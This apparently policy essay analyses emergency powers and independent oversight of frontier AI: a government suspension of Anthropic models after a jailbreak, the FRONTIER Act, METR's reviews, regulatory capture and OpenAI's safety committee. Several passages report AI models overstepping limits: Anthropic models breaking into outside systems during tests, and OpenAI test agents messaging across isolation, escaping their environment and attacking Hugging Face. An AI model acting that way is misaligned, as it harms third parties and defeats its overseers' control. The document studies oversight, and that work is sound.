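The public technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Anthropic ran those tests and gave Moussouris the report, so neither source is fully independent.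 But other cybersecurity experts made the same point about rival models in an open letter to the administration.

This evidence suggests the jailbreak was minor, but officials could not have known that on the first evening. A pause of two or three days while government experts checked would have been easy to defend. An 18-day pause is much harder to justify, unless the government's unpublished tests found something worse.

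### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June. They argued that the company had already resolved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, wanted further fixes. On 26 June a second letter let a group of trusted American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

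Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, promptly report serious jailbreaks to it, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these promises may well make future releases safer. But Anthropic made them while its best products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was in a poor position to refuse.

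### Was the process fair?

Anthropic had some chance to respond. Its executives argued their case by phone before the letter arrived, and its engineers spent about two weeks going through the details with officials. But it had very little notice, whether that means the 90 minutes or the few hours of talks the government describes.

The government explained its order poorly. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* pointed out that the government could have ended speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and what Anthropic had to do about it.

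The decision-maker may also have been biased, because Lutnick acted at the direction of President Trump, whose administration was fighting Anthropic in court. This is a strong reason to have someone outside the dispute check the order, though it doesn't prove the order was retribution.

American export law exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to make a harder argument, such as that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued this in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether the department's order was lawful.

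### What section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would change

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The bill uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Unlike SB 53, it explicitly covers help with cyber weapons.

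Amazon's report alone would probably not have met this test. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic found that other public models could give the same help. But a Secretary could reply that the bill's separate exception for public information covers only information available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Congress would need to clarify this, because a developer will often be able to say that a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

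The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for testing such risks, it must apply them and include the results. The order must describe the dangerous activity and the conditions for lifting the restriction, which would have helped Anthropic in June. The Secretary can limit the order to particular users, uses or means of access. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and can overrule them.

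In an emergency, the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination", without the technical assessment. The developer should normally get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent for them, but must explain why in writing when serving the order and then promptly let the developer try to fix the problem.

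Suppose the developer asks for a hearing on the third day, and the Secretary takes as long as the bill allows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 33 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 40 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
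| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it |

The developer has ten days to apply. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. No provisional order can last more than 45 days, even if the developer applies late or not at all, or the Secretary misses the deadline. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against much the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

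At the hearing, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff must meet the same standard, and they failed to in the Shea case, but a panel separate from the staff heard that case. Under section 8, the Secretary makes the final decision about their own order and can choose the hearing officer.

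A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. Anyone who violates an order risks a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

### The gap before a judge can look

Courts generally can't review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. In the timeline above, the developer could have to wait 40 days before going to court. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without a final order, the ban on review never ends. A Secretary could therefore keep a model offline for more than a month on weak evidence without ever having to defend the decision in court.

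An exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly cover a complaint that one particular order was unfair. A federal court in Washington, D.C. can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit but has no deadline for a ruling, and the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

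The June shutdown lasted 18 days. Under section 8, Commerce could have kept the models offline for just as long without finishing a hearing or going before a judge. Anthropic would have received written reasons and a list of conditions to meet, which might have shortened the talks, but outside review of the order would not have come any sooner.

### Could the government go around section 8?

The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the government restricted a model for that reason in any other way. This clause is meant to prevent improvised orders like the one in June, but the government can avoid it by giving another reason. Lutnick's letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would get the models, and a future Secretary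 could do the same.

Informal pressure is even harder to stop. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The clause covers "any action" that has the effect of restricting a model, so it might apply to such a request. But a company that complies to stay on good terms with the White House is unlikely to sue.

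### The alternatives

| Measure | Who decides first | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Secretary | Bill in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The executive branch | Bill in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | Discussion draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Law, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

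The AI Kill Switch Act, unveiled on 23 July after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The same incident led Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, to seek to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, and he pushed for a committee to take up that bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

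Neither bill looks close to passing. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking a consensus and the president as still opposed to regulation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that only a separate bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting had a chance of passing before 2027. The House bills will lapse in early January.

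Anthropic's proposal became public on 16 October, when Politico published a draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a release that imminently risked a disaster about as large as in the FRONTIER Act, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But Commerce would first have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, even if an independent evaluator had already found a danger. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

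Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some other criticisms.

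Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for a risk to be reduced only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated grounds for concern. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.

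Although the article calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The power covers models on the European market, so it is much less useful than section 8 against a model that a company runs only internally. It is also only four months old, and it is hard to predict how quickly the EU could use it in an emergency.

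### Should a minister or a judge decide first?

Supporters of giving emergency powers to a minister or US cabinet secretary emphasise speed. The executive branch has intelligence agencies and technical staff, while a judge may know nothing about AI and would have to learn from the two sides' experts. A model that runs on its developer's servers can do serious harm within hours. If the developer publishes the model's weights, an order that arrives a day late can't recall the copies.

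They also object to what Anthropic's draft would require the judge to consider. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of allowing the release. Judges would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but the one-sided wording would help a developer's lawyers.

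The argument for involving a judge is partly that the officials who gave the June order were hardly neutral and never had to show their evidence to anyone who was. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making itself harder to stop, but its fear of arbitrary treatment is reasonable. Two days before the shutdown, it had asked that the government be able to block dangerous AI, with legal safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted mandatory testing. Requiring a court's approval is consistent with the request for safeguards, though the October draft makes approval very difficult to get.

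A right to sue afterwards also protects only companies willing to use it. One person told Axios that, after the June order, "companies will not screw with the White House". Anthropic negotiated, while a customer went to court over the export controls. If the government had to ask a judge first, a company would get an independent check without having to sue.

Courts can act quickly when the law allows it. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side, though such an order usually lasts no more than 14 days. But the government must have evidence to present. On the evening of 12 June it had Amazon's report and the results of any tests it had managed to run, and a judge might well have refused the order. Refusal would have been right if the jailbreak was as minor as it now appears, but a cautious judge might also refuse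 when the early evidence of a real danger is just as thin.

A better rule would probably let the minister act immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within about a week. The government would have to prove its case, and the order would lapse unless the judge confirmed it. The FAA's emergency orders already get an outside review within five days, though evaluating an AI model may take longer than deciding whether a pilot should be flying. A hurried hearing on classified evidence would produce some mistakes, so the judge should be able to extend the order briefly or narrow it. Under this rule, Commerce would have had to defend the Fable 5 order in court by about 19 June, 11 days before it lifted the controls.

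## What if the regulator or outside evaluator is captured too?

An employee who can't trust her managers can report to a regulator, and a board that can't trust its chief executive can bring in an outside evaluator. But these outsiders can come to depend on the company. They need its data and often the help of its staff, and some need its money. Even a regulator that avoids this dependence may answer to politicians who want to punish or protect the company.

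### How Boeing's staff came to certify Boeing's aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. The agency has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' staff approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these delegates worked in a company-run unit and reported to Boeing managers. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 delegates.

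In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS, and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates. The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that Boeing staff had worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more scrutiny and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system. A delegate who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests agreed. The report also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the delegates who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the rudder cables.

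Capture explains only part of this. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. But the deception was easier because so few of the FAA's own people knew the details.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. When the second aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, other countries moved first:

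- China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March.
- Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
- Canada acted on 13 March, citing new satellite data, and the United States followed a few hours later.

The FAA, the regulator closest to Boeing, was among the last to act, even if it could say that it was waiting for evidence and China had its own reasons to move quickly. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner.

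### An experiment with pollution auditors

Boeing is one case. The best experimental evidence on outside auditors comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where plants with a high potential to pollute must have a yearly environmental audit. The auditors sent their results to the state regulator, but the plants chose and paid them, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system at about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

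- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, higher than the usual price.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

At plants still under the old system, which hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the old arrangement corrupted the auditors, rather than that Gujarat happened to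 have dishonest ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

The researchers made the changes together, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The results also depended on a regulator that could shut a plant down, and honest reports would probably have changed little if the regulator never acted on them.

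### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No law entitles METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to see anything at Anthropic. It reviews the company's risk reports because Anthropic lets it.

On 20 October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. The reviewers agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of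 the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or delete any part of it. Anthropic deleted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that none of their conclusions changed before publication. The review is evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on, but it can't show what would have happened if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

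Anthropic had offered better terms five days before the review came out, but they did not apply to that review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six researchers get company laptops and office space, according to Syzov (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

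The next big assessment showed little of this openness. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible worry, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for the conclusions, much as they had to take OpenAI's word for the WilmerHale findings.

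METR's access has still produced information that the public would otherwise lack:

- In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It thought the evidence in that risk report was inadequate, though it accepted the conclusion on other grounds.
- Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which came to light because staff were assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the first search had missed.
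- In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the report was less certain, and called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

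Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

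He is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't stop a release and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The charge that METR isn't independent is harder to settle. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment but received free tokens, the units in which companies sell AI use. In its reviews of May, October and November 2026, METR challenged parts of Anthropic's risk reports but accepted the conclusion that risk was low. METR might be in the habit of going easy on its hosts, or the conclusion might have been correct each time. A second evaluator with the same access but no social ties to the company would help show which explanation is right.

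### Who would hire and pay the FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

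IVOs would have legal powers that METR lacks. A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer version first. The assessments would also cover internal use.

But the developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it, as the plants in Gujarat did. Nothing in the bill's section on IVOs stops a developer from replacing a strict one with a lenient one. With so few companies above the threshold, losing a single client could ruin an IVO.

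The bill also requires the department to write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose where their money comes from. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and loses the licence if that independence is later compromised. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would review IVOs' independence every year.

The bill would also require developers to hire a separate auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. It forbids any financial interest between that auditor and the developer, and forbids pay that depends on the audit's results. It sets neither rule for IVOs, whose judgments matter more, and the omission looks accidental. The department could add both rules by regulation, but Congress could add them to the bill in one sentence.

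An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified lacked adequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a strong incentive to warn of problems, though the penalty comes only after something has gone wrong. Victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This limit makes it safer for small evaluators to enter the market, but removes a pressure that keeps other auditors careful.

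If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order under section 8. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, not when it first sees alarming results, so an IVO afraid of losing its client could delay the referral by asking for more tests.

| | Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | IVO under the bill |
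|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Chance | Anthropic | The developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | Central pool | METR's own funds, plus free tokens from Anthropic | Presumably the developer |
| Repeat measurements | Random sample | Not required | The department may order them |
| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in year two | Reputation | Keeping the licence |

Congress could bring the bill much closer to the Gujarat model. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the department could assign IVOs, pay them from that fund, and choose some assessments at random for a second team to repeat.

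AI evaluations are harder to check than measurements of chimney smoke, though, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is misaligned, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. There may also be only a few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would sometimes give a developer a team that doesn't know its systems. It would make sense to start with results that a second team can reproduce, such as scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and to leave broader judgments to evaluators who serve long fixed terms.

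### An industry body, and what Meta's board has taught

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for the American brokerage firms that fund it. The new body would test advanced models before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

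The SEC's oversight of FINRA weakens the comparison. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, but the SEC has to approve its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI testing body without a supervisor would depend on AI companies for its funding, for the models it tests, and perhaps for its authority. Competitors have some reason to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in tests that all of them can pass and in keeping stricter regulators away. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessors "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Someone also has to require companies to fix the problems assessors find.

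Meta, the owner of Facebook, has tried something similar. Its Oversight Board rules on whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. The rulings bind Meta, and the board's money comes from a trust that Meta can't revoke, but the board's wider recommendations are only advice. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), Suzanne Nossel, a board member, draws on this experience to assess what AI oversight would need. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. For an AI company, this would mean giving up powers before a profitable release tempts it to use them.

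Nossel has also criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, because nobody can enforce it and it gives users no rights. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, a Tech Policy Press article by her fellow board members, mentions this criticism and urges AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Outsiders could then compare the reasoning across decisions, which would make capture easier to spot.

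Meta's Oversight Board offers mixed evidence for this approach. Meta has carried out 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations, according to Social Media Today, but this figure doesn't show how many of them went against Meta's interests. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, argues that the board has avoided the hardest questions. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily. A similar board for AI might rule well on individual complaints but have no say over whether a company releases an AI model.

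### When the overseer answers to a politician

An overseer that is fully independent of industry can still act for the wrong reasons if a president or minister controls it. Defences against capture by companies can increase this risk. If the government appoints and pays evaluators instead of the companies, that reduces capture by the companies but gives more power to whoever runs the government.

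One example is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and it threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. The government's best argument is that a military must be able to rely on its suppliers, and that it can buy from someone else if it dislikes their terms. But the Pentagon could have switched suppliers without calling Anthropic a security threat.

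In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. In April an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge under another procurement law, declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, but they show that a company can get quick relief from a court against political punishment, and that the relief may be incomplete.

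Congress has traditionally protected some regulators by forbidding the president to dismiss their leaders without good cause. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming she had done anything wrong. The Court let him keep her out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, and at the hearing that December, most justices seemed inclined to side with him. Anyone designing an AI regulator should therefore not count on job protection to keep it independent.

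The FRONTIER Act doesn't try to make its regulator independent of the president. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs). An administration hostile to a developer could put pressure on the developer's IVO by threatening its licence, and a friendly one could approve a weak IVO. Expert panels would advise on these decisions but could not block them. Fixed-term licences, written reasons for revoking one and a quick appeal to a judge would all help, even if the president can have the Under Secretary dismissed. The yearly independence review is also harder to influence, because the Government Accountability Office conducts it and the president can't dismiss that office's head.

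### Would several overseers be safer than one?

Since any overseer can fail, the obvious safeguard is to have several. An article in Just Security calls for oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users to act "as counterweights". The 737 MAX groundings support this, because regulators in China and Europe grounded the plane before the FAA did.

Having several overseers gives more protection if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose four of them each have a 40% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if they all rely on the same test results from the developer, and those results are wrong, they may all miss it. Something like this happened before the 737 MAX crashes. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification of the plane, and the FAA had relied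 on Boeing, so much of what looked like several layers of checking came from one company.

Adding overseers also leads to more mistaken holds. If each of the four independently has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe model, and any of them can stop it alone, the model has almost a one in five chance of being held up. Delays can also add up. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, and Europe followed two months later after its own review, but passengers in China didn't board one until 2023.

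Blame is harder to assign when several bodies share oversight. An IVO could say that it had sent its report to the department, the department could say that the IVO had not called the risk imminent, and the company's directors could say that they had relied on both. All three might be telling the truth. To prevent this, the law could let several bodies impose a short hold but make one of them responsible for the final decision and require it to publish its reasons. At least one of the others should gather its own evidence, for example by running its own tests on the model.

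## Who inside an AI company can block a release today?

Outside overseers get most of their information about a model from the company that built it, so the people best placed to stop a dangerous release are usually insiders. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can overrule that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other executive decide, and the board can overrule them. Google, Meta and xAI have no independent body that can overrule a release decision as OpenAI's committee can.

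### How a release moves through OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the PBC and can appoint and remove all its directors.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides on a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is outside this management chain and can demand more safeguards or stop the release.

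The advisory group and the chief executive work under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's SB 53 and EU rules. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this newer document, which mostly covers models released to the public. The Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside the company.

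### What OpenAI agreed with California

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and both reviewed the restructuring. California agreed not to object in return for written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four that matter most for releases:

- On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
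- A contract between the PBC and the nonprofit gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the PBC, but can attend all of its board and committee meetings.

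The first commitment goes further than the usual rule for a PBC. The nonprofit must also tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, and give 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. These notices could matter soon, because OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or earlier.

OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the SSC's approval. The SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", but the agreement mentions only the halting of a release. The SSC may also be able to stop a training run or a risky internal test, but a manager who wanted to continue could argue that the agreement doesn't give it that power.

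The nonprofit isn't financially neutral either. Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's stake, which is meant to fund its charitable work, at close to $200 billion. If the SSC stopped an important release, the nonprofit could lose billions. The mission-only rule forbids directors to weigh that loss as stockholders would, but it is hard to prove what a director considered when voting.

### Has the committee used its powers?

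Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who chairs the SSC, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, its questions or requests for more data had ended up delaying a release. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the SSC affects releases, but Kolter did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for short delays that did the company little harm.

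Kolter's separation from the business is unusual at OpenAI. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September, every other director it knew of sat on both boards. OpenAI had recently added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both, and each runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to feature on its website. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." On safety questions, the two boards have the same legal duty to the mission, so serving on both doesn't create contradictory obligations. But directors who have approved a revenue plan may find it awkward to block a launch that the plan depends on.

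Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. He helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, once worked at OpenAI, and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable.

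His statement doesn't discuss conflicts of interest, and there seems to have been no public dispute about one. His past roles at OpenAI and a competitor are worth disclosing, but neither gives him a current stake in a release. His views on risk aren't a conflict of interest, though a manager whose model he voted to stop might say he had made up his mind beforehand.

Christiano attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI had promised California that within a year a second nonprofit director, besides Kolter, would stay off the PBC's board. His appointment serves that purpose, although the agreement refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

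The SSC's members are all part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the business, though it had hired several people to work on grants. But the agreement requires the PBC to provide the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Kolter and Christiano could therefore ask for a team of engineers, but they would need the support of directors who also sit on the PBC's board.

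### What reached the committee before the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI models that the company was still testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand, largely from the company's own disclosures:

- In May a team saw that AI agents working on separate tasks, which should have been isolated from each other, were exchanging messages. Nobody understood how serious this was.
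- On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.
- After the attack, a week went by before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

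OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee was in much the same position as the directors in 2023 who hadn't heard from Altman about the release of ChatGPT, and more information would help. If someone did, the committee let the tests continue, which would be a failure of judgment or expertise.

The agreement with California entitles Kolter to the safety information that the PBC's board receives. But if managers treat an incident as routine and don't report it to that board, he has no clear right to hear about it. The people who chose to continue on 27 June and 7 July were also deciding about testing, not release, so the SSC's best-known power, blocking a release, would not have applied.

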